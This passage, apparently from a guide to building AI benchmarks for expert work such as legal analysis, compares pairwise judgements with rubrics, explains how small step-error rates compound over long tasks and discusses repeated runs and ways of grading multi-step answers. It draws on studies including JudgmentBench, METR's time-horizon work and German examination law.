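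A benchmark that ranks systems needs far fewer comparisons per answer, because it can combine choices across questions to give each system a single strength. With five systems and 100 questions, comparing every pair of systems once on each question produces 1,000 choices, and each system takes part in 400 of them.

### Pairs against rubrics on 30 legal tasks

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers use both methods on the same 30 tasks. The tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, along with rubrics that legal experts had written and reviewed. One task was to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another was to draft questions for potential jurors.

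These tasks have no answer key, so the researchers created answers whose intended ranking they knew. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" work, judged by analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. It wrote 50 answers per task at each level, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad answer. The differences between levels were deliberately small, and GPT-5.4 preferred an excellent answer to a good one only 69% of the time.

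The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. On one task, a lawyer used the rubric to score an answer from each level. On the next, the lawyer chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

| | Pairs | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 choices | 1,539 scores |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after combining all the lawyers' judgements on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
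| How often one lawyer's judgement favoured the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

With three answers, the rank correlation is 1 if the order is right and 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped. The average would be about 0.908 if 24 or 25 of the 30 tasks came out in the right order and the rest had one such swap. Random orders would average 0, so the rubrics' 0.150 is poor. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from 0.49 to 1.02, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

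### How weak single choices made a strong ranking

Lawyers choosing between two answers picked the wrong one about a third of the time. The combined ranking was much more accurate because it drew on 1,530 choices, 17 for each of the 90 combinations of task and pair.

Suppose that every choice is independent and has a 66.9% chance of being right. A majority of 17 is right if at least nine choices are, and the probability of that is

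sum over k from 9 to 17 of C(17, k) × 0.669^k × 0.331^(17 − k) ≈ 0.93

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the 17 choices. If the three majorities within a task were also independent, all three would be right in 0.93³, or about 80%, of tasks. That is 24 of the 30, close to the actual result.

The calculation doesn't account for the fact that some pairs were harder than others, so the chance of being right varied. It also treats the lawyers' errors as independent, which they weren't fully, partly because the same lawyer judged all three pairs in a task. If most graders share a bias, adding more graders makes the majority more likely to follow it.

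Averaging rubric scores didn't help in the same way. The average scores put the higher-level answer first in only 53% to 60% of tasks, depending on which two levels were compared. *JudgmentBench* partly explains why. On any single criterion, answers from two different levels earned the same points about three quarters of the time. When an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent answer earned more points in 14.1% of these comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Averaging across more graders can reduce random errors in a rubric score, but it can't reveal a difference in quality that the criteria don't measure.

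### Were the lawyers choosing the longer answer?

The better answers also tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues checked how much length mattered. They regenerated the lower-level answer in 300 pairs to reverse which answer was longer, and had lawyers from the original study judge the new pairs. The higher-level answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the win rate without the effect of length is the midpoint, 57%. Length then accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. A majority vote of 17 lawyers who were each right 57% of the time would be right only 72% of the time, well below 93%.

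This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal answer may cover an exception that a shorter one misses, and the regenerated answers may have improved as they got longer. But the experiment makes the 0.908 much weaker evidence that lawyers recognised subtle differences in quality. A builder who repeats the experiment should include pairs of similar length from the start.

### Other objections to the experiment

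In real work, one memo may have deeper analysis while another is more precise. The prompts in this experiment raised or lowered all six qualities together, which may have made an overall choice unusually easy. Yang and colleagues later tested answers with mixed strengths, such as excellent precision but intermediate depth. GPT-5.4 chose the answer with the higher average level 58% of the time when comparing pairs and 45% of the time when using rubrics. The advantage of pairs was about as large as before, but no lawyers judged these answers, so it is still unclear whether human graders would have the same advantage when strengths are mixed.

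Nagl points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so they may simply have been poor rubrics for this purpose. The researchers examined five of them and found that 80% of the criteria related to the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. Three competent answers could all mention the required points and differ mainly in how well they dealt with those points.

Penalties can also make a rubric rank answers wrongly, as they did when GPT-5.4 was the grader. It gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, leaving the excellent answers with the lowest score. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which it scored the excellent answers above the intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers'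 results, so penalties don't explain why rubrics worked badly for them. A builder can check for the problem by calculating the ranking with and without penalties.

A study of US law exams found no advantage in comparing answers in pairs. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as graders in four subjects. With a detailed rubric, the models' grades correlated with the professors' at up to 0.93. According to Nagl, the study covered 205 student scripts, and having GPT-5 compare scripts in pairs with the rubric added nothing. The study compared each model grade with that of the professor whose rubric the model used, which probably favoured the rubric.

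The two studies also graded different kinds of answers. Students often miss whole issues, and rubrics detect these omissions well. The answers in *JudgmentBench* all came from one strong model and mostly met the same criteria. This suggests that rubrics work best when answers differ in what they cover, while comparing pairs becomes more useful when all the answers cover the main points but some are better argued. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

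### High reliability with hurried reading

Egelandsdal and Færstad tested pairwise comparison on real exam papers, which have no constructed quality levels. Nine examiners compared 107 Norwegian law exams that they or other graders had already marked in the ordinary way. Each paper appeared in about 15 comparisons. Reliability was high, at .85 for the 48 tax law papers and .89 for the 59 climate law papers.

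The resulting grades matched the original ones for 42% of tax papers and 49% of climate papers, and more than 90% in each course were within one grade. The original grades weren't a perfect standard either, so the researchers had experts review the papers whose grades differed. Of the 26 papers that gained a grade in the pairwise ranking, 13 stood out for fluent, readable writing and four for lacking it. Of the 25 that lost a grade, 17 were hard to read and none stood out as fluent. One tax paper rose from C to A because of a clear structure that, in the reviewers' view, hid superficial reasoning.

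Speed is a likely cause. Two climate law examiners typically took 18 to 24 seconds to compare two papers of 1,000 to 3,000 words each, which isn't enough time to read them. Some examiners admitted to reading only parts. The tax law examiners had to write a short reason for each choice, and their median times ranged from 2 to 22 minutes. Their papers were also longer, so it's unclear how much the written reasons slowed them down. A builder should still ask for a brief reason and check the time logs, because a ranking can be very reliable even if the examiners all skimmed for the same features.

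A ranking also has no pass mark or grade boundaries. The tax law coordinator spent nearly 10 hours setting the boundaries, mostly by rereading papers near the possible ones. With the chosen boundaries, the share of tax papers that gained a grade was 12.5 percentage points lower than the share that lost one. Moving each boundary two places in one direction widened that gap to 25 points, while moving each two places in the other direction made the share that gained a grade 6 points higher than the share that lost one.

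A ranking also doesn't show why an answer placed where it did. A student who asks why a paper failed learns little from hearing that it lost 11 of 15 comparisons. Nagl considers this a serious obstacle to using comparisons in exams, where German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. Developers who want to improve a system also need to know what its answers lacked.

### Comparing AI with human professionals

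Comparing every system with the same human work can give pairwise results a fixed meaning. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, does this for tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and produced a piece of work for each, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts from the same occupation then compared that work with an AI system's, without knowing which was which, and judged one better or called them equal.

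At the launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result. Experts judged its work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. These figures count ties as successes, so a system that tied every time would score 100%. Counting a tie as half a win would give that system 50%, which is easier to interpret.

Each system is compared with human work, so adding a new system doesn't change an older one's score. But the result depends on how good the human work is, and the comparison becomes less useful once the best systems nearly always win. Comparing the systems with each other can still separate them then. Appearance may also affect the result. OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy.

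Salinas et al. (2026) had law professors compare answers by AI systems with answers by other instructors. Each professor judged about 150 to 200 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, beat the instructors in 76% of comparisons on average. The professors could also flag any answer as harmful to a student's learning. A win rate alone can miss such harm, because a system might win most of its comparisons and still give harmful advice in the rest.

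### Public voting leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, collects comparisons from the public. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site uses a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each chatbot's strength from the votes, and reports it on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of the time.

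The site collects votes on a wide range of real questions, but the voters choose the questions and needn't know anything about the subject. Someone who asks about a contract clause may be unable to tell whether a confident answer relies on a real case. Critics also argued that voters rewarded length and attractive formatting. The operators responded with a statistical correction for style and made it part of the default ranking in 2025. This correction can also remove a deserved advantage if longer answers were better because of what they added.

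Companies can also influence a public ranking through what they submit. Singh, Nan and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study. But if a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, random error will make that score about two standard errors too high on average. The operators of a leaderboard can prevent this by publishing every result or by retesting the chosen variant with new votes.

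Some leaderboards use a model grader instead of voters. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 53 published improvements in win rate and found that 70% were too small for tests of the usual size to detect. In Anand's own experiment, model graders chose a system 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so graders should see each pair in both orders.

Pairwise voting remains a standard way to rank chatbots. In October 2026, Nagl judged that pairwise comparison, as currently used, suits leaderboards better than exams. For a benchmark in law or medicine, a public vote can show which answers people like, but it can't replace comparisons by qualified experts.

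### Choosing between pairs, rubrics and both

Comparing answers in pairs is the better choice when the aim is to rank systems, the answers all cover the main points, and experts can recognise quality more easily than describe it. It also suits graders who differ in how they use a scale. Anand found that when model graders gave scores from 0 to 5, they disagreed about which systems were better, and adding questions couldn't remove this disagreement. The disagreement almost disappeared when they chose between two answers instead.

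Rubrics are better when the score has to show whether an answer is good enough or what it lacks. An answer can win a comparison because the other answer is worse, even if both rely on an invented case. Rubrics also suit questions with a few essential points that a hurried grader might miss.

A benchmark can combine the two methods. Experts can compare answers in pairs to produce the ranking, and separately check each answer for a short list of fatal errors, as the law professors did when they flagged harmful answers. To add a pass mark, the builder can include an answer that the panel agrees only just passes, and report how often each system beats it. A benchmark with fixed items can reuse that answer, unlike university exams whose questions change every semester. Graders can also read a rubric before they choose, though the US exam study found no benefit from this when the grader was a model.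 Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested comparisons with a fixed anchor and a written reason for each criterion.

Experts' choices between pairs of answers can also provide the expert ranking for a rubric's trial run. Making 300 choices takes about 10 hours of expert time at the speed of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. If the rubric often gives the higher score to the answer that experts rejected, the builder can read those pairs and look for a missing criterion, a badly chosen weight or a preference for length among the experts.

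## Why small error rates decide success on long tasks

Two good systems can look almost the same on a test of short, separate answers but differ greatly on tasks with many steps. Suppose a company buying a competitor asks an AI system to read 200 employment contracts and list every non-compete clause that a court would refuse to enforce. A system that reads 99% of contracts correctly has a 13% chance of producing a list with no mistakes. One that reads 99.9% correctly has an 82% chance. An expert comparing the two systems on a few dozen single clauses would probably see no difference.

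### From step accuracy to horizon length

Step accuracy is the probability that a system does one step of a task correctly. If every step has the same probability p of success, whatever happened before it, then the system gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability

P(success after n steps) = p^n

Horizon length is the number of steps at which success falls to a stated level s, usually 50%. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

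horizon length = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a step accuracy of 0.99 and a success level of 50%, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Success after 10 steps | Success after 100 steps | Success after 1,000 steps | 90% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 1 step | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 10 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 105 steps | 693 steps |

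When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can make fast progress look slow. If a system's 50% horizon doubles with each version, from 10 steps to 20, 40 and 80, its step accuracy rises from 93.3% to 96.6%, 98.3% and 99.1%. On a test of single steps, the gains shrink from 3.3 points to 1.7 and then 0.9, and a reader might conclude that progress was slowing.

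### Errors that don't sink the task

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task because nothing corrects it.

The last assumption is often too strict for open-ended work, where an essay can still be good despite a weak paragraph. If the company buying its competitor can tolerate up to two mistakes in the list of 200 contracts, the system with 99% accuracy succeeds 68% of the time instead of 13%. A builder therefore has to decide which errors make the whole task fail before using p^n to predict success, just as a rubric's author has to decide which errors cap the score.

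Systems can also recover from errors. If a system or its user catches and fixes a share c of the errors, then

effective step accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

If a system gets 99% of steps right, catching 90% of its errors raises its effective accuracy to 99.9%. Its 50% horizon, the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without an uncaught error, grows from 69 to 693, even though the system is no better at performing each step.

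That calculation holds only if the checker never spoils a correct step. If it wrongly changes 1% of the correct steps, which make up 99% of the total, it adds errors to 0.99% of all steps. With the 0.1% that it fails to catch, the error rate is 1.09%, slightly higher than with no checker. So when a benchmark includes a checking stage, the builder should count the good steps that the checker broke as well as the bad ones that it fixed.

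The checker also needs a way to notice errors that the system missed the first time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they get outside information. Programmers can get this information from tests, but contested legal or philosophical judgements often come with nothing comparable, so recovering from errors probably extends horizons less for such judgements than for programming.

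### Adding up a long list

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant. To rule out failures caused by ignorance or bad planning, they gave the model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "river" is 37, "table" is −12 and "cloud" is 50, the correct totals after each word are 37, 25 and 75.

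The researchers ran this test on seven openly available models of different sizes, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless record fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would bring that chance down to 50% at turn 15, so the models' first-turn accuracy gave a much too optimistic forecast.

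One reason was that accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake carried forward couldn't alone explain the decline. They considered two explanations. Models might handle long conversations badly in general, or they might make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

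To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A possible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains another error.

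Larger models handled long tasks better. Several with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but they still got worse when it contained some.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely unaffected by their earlier mistakes. In the Qwen3 family, they were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain this. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the text. Telling ordinary models to check their own answers helped only partly, but deleting the earlier history reduced the problem.

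The task is artificial, and the researchers consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for real work. A follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), shows how much the results depend on what each step requires. It used the same range of Qwen3 models but replaced the running sum with a counter that only had to go up by one, and the models kept the counter correct where they had failed to keep the sum. Inserting extra blocks of text, however, harmed their accuracy on the counter far more than on the current item. A similar failure in legal review would be a system that reads each new contract well but loses track of what it has already found. A benchmark builder could test for this by asking for the running tally at several points.

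### How newer models do

The 2025 study also measured how many additions leading models could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Those models are now history, but their scores illustrate how much a short test can miss:

| Model (2025) | Additions at 80% success | Constant step accuracy that would produce this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
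| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

On a test of a hundred separate additions, all three would probably have scored 99 or 100.

Tests from autumn 2026 use harder steps, and current models still lose ground as the steps accumulate. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) gave six models tasks to carry out by typing commands on a computer, and divided each task into segments. Among runs that reached a segment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed it 88% of the time on average and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, those rates turned into overall success rates of 47% and 16%. (The averages are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power has to give about the right answer. The match is arithmetic and doesn't show that the segments are independent.)

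*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated scientific discovery, found that a strong model solved most short investigations but only 8 of the 14 that had eight stages. A scripted program solved 13 of the same 14. If all stages were equally hard, the model's result would correspond to about a 93% chance of passing each stage, though 14 investigations are too few for a precise estimate.

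The failures in longer trials, with 12 to 20 stages, look less like random slips. In all 32, the model used up its entire budget. In 29, it never filled its notebook, and in the other three, it filled the notebook only after it could no longer see the readings it needed. This suggests that poor note-taking caused many of the failures. If so, better note-taking might help more than higher accuracy on each stage.

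The software around a model also affects its performance on long tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models wrote code to simulate three-dimensional worlds. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. Its score stayed comparatively stable when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A published horizon therefore applies to a model and its software together, and a benchmark should name both.

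### Failure rates over the course of a task

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In early 2025, METR tested models on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and found that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leader, had a horizon of 59 minutes, or 15 minutes for an 80% success rate. Both figures are long out of date, but researchers have learned a lot from the shape of the curve that relates success rate to task length.

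Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for that shape. An agent may have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

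The rule is again p^n, with n counting minutes instead of steps. Under this rule, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

The people who attempted METR's tasks didn't fail at a constant rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would halve with every further hour and a half, falling to 0.4% at twelve hours (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours). They still succeeded on more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks.

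A year later it turned out that the agents didn't fit it either. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted the result and gave up the constant rate. The curve is called a Weibull distribution, and for a task of length t and a 50% horizon of T it can be written as

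P(success) = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6. For humans, k was about 0.37.

| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
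| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Each column uses that group's own 50% horizon, so the table compares the shapes of the curves, not the abilities of people and machines. The last figure for humans is consistent with the success rate above 20% that Ord noticed at twelve hours.

Assuming a constant failure rate therefore makes predictions too pessimistic for very long tasks and too optimistic for short ones. At a tenth of the horizon, for example, an agent with k = 0.6 fails 16% of the time, rather than the 7% a constant rate predicts. Being too optimistic about short tasks probably does more harm, since people tend to delegate them without checking the results.

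The models had improved over the years by failing less often on tasks of every length, while k had hardly changed. The analysis stops at Claude Opus 4.5, so whether this holds for the newest models is unknown. METR's tasks could also be scored by a program, so the curve may look different for work that experts have to judge.

### Do agents get steadier, or are the surviving tasks easier?

The falling failure rate and the growing number of errors in the running-sum experiment don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Sinha and colleagues followed the same task from turn to turn, whereas Hamilton inferred the failure rate from METR's comparison of success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks.

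Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a falling rate even if the rate is constant within each task. Suppose that an agent's step accuracy is 95% on half of its tasks and 99.9% on the other half. A researcher who doesn't know which is which sees only the average:

| Number of steps | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average | Constant rate fitted at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99% | 79% | 88% |
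| 50 | 8% | 95% | 51% | 51% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 82% | 41% | 7% |

The average is below the constant-rate prediction for short tasks and far above it for long ones, which is the pattern in METR's data. But the agent in this example never recovers from an error or becomes less error-prone as it works. Nearly all of its failures on hard tasks come early, so the remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, both for tasks of different difficulty and for people of different ability. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes would also produce a falling failure rate, and it is hard to distinguish these explanations using METR's data.

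A builder can do better by giving the same kind of task at several lengths. In the contract example, a system could review sets of 10, 40 and 160 contracts drawn at random from the same pile. If it produces a flawless list for 67% of the sets of 40, a constant error rate would give 0.67^4, or 20%, for the sets of 160. A much higher result suggests the system is learning from earlier contracts or correcting itself, and a much lower one suggests it is losing track. Drawing at random keeps the average difficulty the same at every length. However, if whole sets differ in difficulty, the mixing problem returns.

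### Choosing the length of the items

An item separates systems best when some systems pass it and others fail. Two systems with step accuracies of 99% and 99.9% succeed on 90% and 99% of ten-step tasks, but on 37% and 90% of hundred-step tasks. At 5,000 steps, both fail almost every time. The most useful items are those near the tested systems' 50% horizons. These horizons grow quickly, so the builder should also include some items that are too long for any current system. In the study of command-line tasks, 90 tasks had results for all six models, including 29 that no model passed. Those 29 tasks couldn't separate the six models, but they may separate later ones.

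Very long items provide little information if they are scored only as pass or fail. According to Chen and colleagues, this is why researchers who train or evaluate agents on long tasks have been turning to signals from intermediate steps. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives partial credit, and for several middle-ranking models the average credit, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.2 to 0.5 higher than the share of tasks they solved. But partial credit requires someone to decide which intermediate steps count and how to mark them.

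METR uses a 50% success level because it is the easiest to estimate, and it works well for comparing models. But a client who wants legal advice needs a success rate much closer to 99%, and the 99% horizon is hard to infer from the 50% horizon. If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. With k = 0.6, it is about 1/1,160. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon would be nearly nine minutes in the first case and about half a minute in the second.

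The data aren't enough to decide which kind of curve to use. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible, but he considers horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". A builder who needs to know how long a task can be before success drops below 99% has to run many short tasks and count the failures.

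### How many error-free steps are enough?

Showing that errors are rare takes a lot of evidence. A system that makes an error on one step in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps without any, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. So a builder needs about 3,000 error-free steps to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. If one error turns up, the builder needs about 4,700 steps in total. With 300 error-free steps, the builder can only be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

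These numbers assume that errors are independent. Thirty runs of the same hundred-step task provide less evidence than 3,000 varied steps, because a system that happens to be good at that task will succeed every time.

On questions of judgement, the graders' own mistakes also limit how low an error rate a benchmark can measure. If experts wrongly fail 1% of good steps, which would be an excellent record for most panels, they will report about 30 errors in 3,000 perfect steps. No amount of marking by those experts could show directly that a system's error rate is below 0.1%. The builder could have a second expert review every reported error, which removes most of the false ones. The builder could also grade only the finished work and give up on estimating the accuracy of single steps. If experts can judge the result of a hundred-step task with confidence, they then make one decision instead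 of a hundred.

### Running the same question more than once

A single run per question can't show whether a system's errors are predictable. Suppose two systems both score 90% on a test of ten questions. One always gets the same nine right and fails the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. If each system answers every question four times, the first will get all four answers right on 90% of the questions, but the second will do so on only about 66%. Users can learn to avoid the kind of question the first system fails, but they have to check every answer from the second.

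Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this idea in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions about text and images, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

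The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. The strictest measure is based on families of four related questions, and a family counts only if the model answers all four correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. On this measure the same models averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The results also show that the top models' errors were not independent. If they had been, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.97^16 = 61% of the time, and the top five did much better than that. The highest-scoring model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly. With independent errors it would have scored 70% on the strict measure, but it scored 92.4%. Its errors must have clustered, meaning that it failed repeatedly on some questions and never failed on most. Visual perception errors accounted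 for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and more reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

This clustering affects predictions about long tasks. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if the errors compound. By the formula, that happens once a task has more than about 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or 34 at 98%. But an agent that seldom faces the kinds of steps it does badly would get through many more steps before failing, and one that had to count objects in pictures at every step might fail much sooner. To predict performance on a particular job, a builder should estimate step accuracy from the kinds of steps the job contains.

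Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. A model can also score below 100% and still do better than people. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, less than the leading models scored.

Repeated runs are just as useful for open-ended questions, but a score that requires all 16 answers to pass is less useful because it compounds the grader's mistakes as well as the system's. If a grader wrongly failed 3% of good answers, a perfect system would score 61%. Humanity's First Exam avoids most of this problem because its questions have short, definite answers.

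For a legal memo or a research plan, a builder can run each item several times and publish the average mark, the lowest mark and the share of runs with a fatal error. Some of the variation between runs comes from the grader, and the builder can measure how much by having the same answer graded twice. Suppose that marks for different runs of an item have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that repeated marks for the same answer have a standard deviation of 1.0. Subtracting the variances leaves 2.25 − 1.00 = 1.25, so the quality of the system's answers has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between runs.

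## Grading answers built in many steps

Partial credit on a long task depends on what the grader marks, so the same answer can get very different scores. Outcome grading marks only the end result, step grading marks every step, and first-error grading records where the answer first goes wrong.

### One answer, three methods

Suppose an item asks whether the employer in the Tillman case can keep the employee out of her new job, and until when. She left on 31 January, and the clause lasts six months. A system answers:

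1. A court enforces such a clause only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect the employer's business.
2. Being "interested" in a business doesn't include owning shares in it.
3. So the clause goes no further than necessary.
4. The contract also has a confidentiality clause, which isn't in dispute.
5. Six months from 31 January is 31 July.
6. So the employer can keep her out until 31 July.

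The answer reaches the right conclusion only by luck. Step 2 uses the reading that the Supreme Court rejected, and step 3 follows from that mistake. Step 4 is unnecessary but harmless, and step 5 is correct whatever "interested" means.

Outcome grading gives this answer full marks. First-error grading records a mistake at step 2 and ignores the rest. The result of step grading depends on how the grader treats the steps that rely on the mistake:

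| Step | Judged on the correct law | Judged on the answer's own step 2 | Dependent steps count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| 5 | Right | Right | Right |
| 6 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Number right | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Outcome grading can't detect when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer by luck, which is common when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a system reasons correctly on 60% of yes-or-no questions and guesses half of the others right. It scores 80%, and a quarter of its correct answers are lucky. If the questions instead ask for a number that faulty reasoning gets right only 1% of the time, the system scores 60.4%, and fewer than 1% of its correct answers are lucky. Outcome grading can also be too harsh, since an answer with perfect legal analysis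 would fail if it miscounted the months.

First-error grading ignores sound work after the first mistake. A system that makes a mistake at step 3 and then corrects it gets the same result as one that bases every later step on that mistake. This method also treats a trivial early mistake as worse than a disastrous late one.

If every true statement earns a point, a system can raise its score by adding true steps that don't help answer the question. Leaving those steps out of the total prevents this. The number of steps also depends on how finely a grader divides the text, so it's better to assign points to the expected steps in advance than to count sentences.

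### Penalising a mistake only once

German examination law has well-developed rules for steps that go wrong because of an earlier mistake. Nagl describes a follow-on error as reasoning that can be criticized only because of a decision the candidate made earlier. In 2018, a court treated a second penalty for such an error as impermissible double counting. Examiners judge the later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision and count any new errors separately.

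The rule has exceptions. Germany's chambers of industry and commerce (IHK) run vocational exams, and their newsletter for examiners, *Prüfungspraxis*, explained the law in 2022 with a simple sum. A candidate has to add 27 and 25, then add 13 to the result. The candidate gets 51 instead of 52 and ends with 64 instead of 65. A second deduction would be hard to justify, because 51 + 13 is 64. But it could be justified if the first result was so implausible that the candidate should have noticed, or if the rest of the solution was fragmentary and superficial.

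According to IHK, the German chamber of industry and commerce, deducting points for an error caused by an earlier one isn't automatically unlawful, but doing so every time would be arbitrary. Examiners must also keep reading after the first mistake, even if they expect the rest to be wrong. Grading that stops at the first error would therefore break these exam rules.

The law doesn't guarantee full credit for the later steps either. In *Erfolglose Rüge gegen Bewertung juristischer Klausur* (2022), a ruling by Munich's administrative court (VG München), a law student had sued for a better mark. One exam question concerned a person who had failed to stop a bribe. The examiners thought stepping in would have made no difference, because an earlier promise of payment had already completed the offence. The student assumed it would have helped, without discussing the earlier promise, and went on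 to examine whether the person had a legal duty to act.

The examiners didn't count that discussion as an error, but they gave it no special credit. The court accepted this and held that examiners need not give correct work that follows a poorly reasoned step the same credit as work that follows a sound one.

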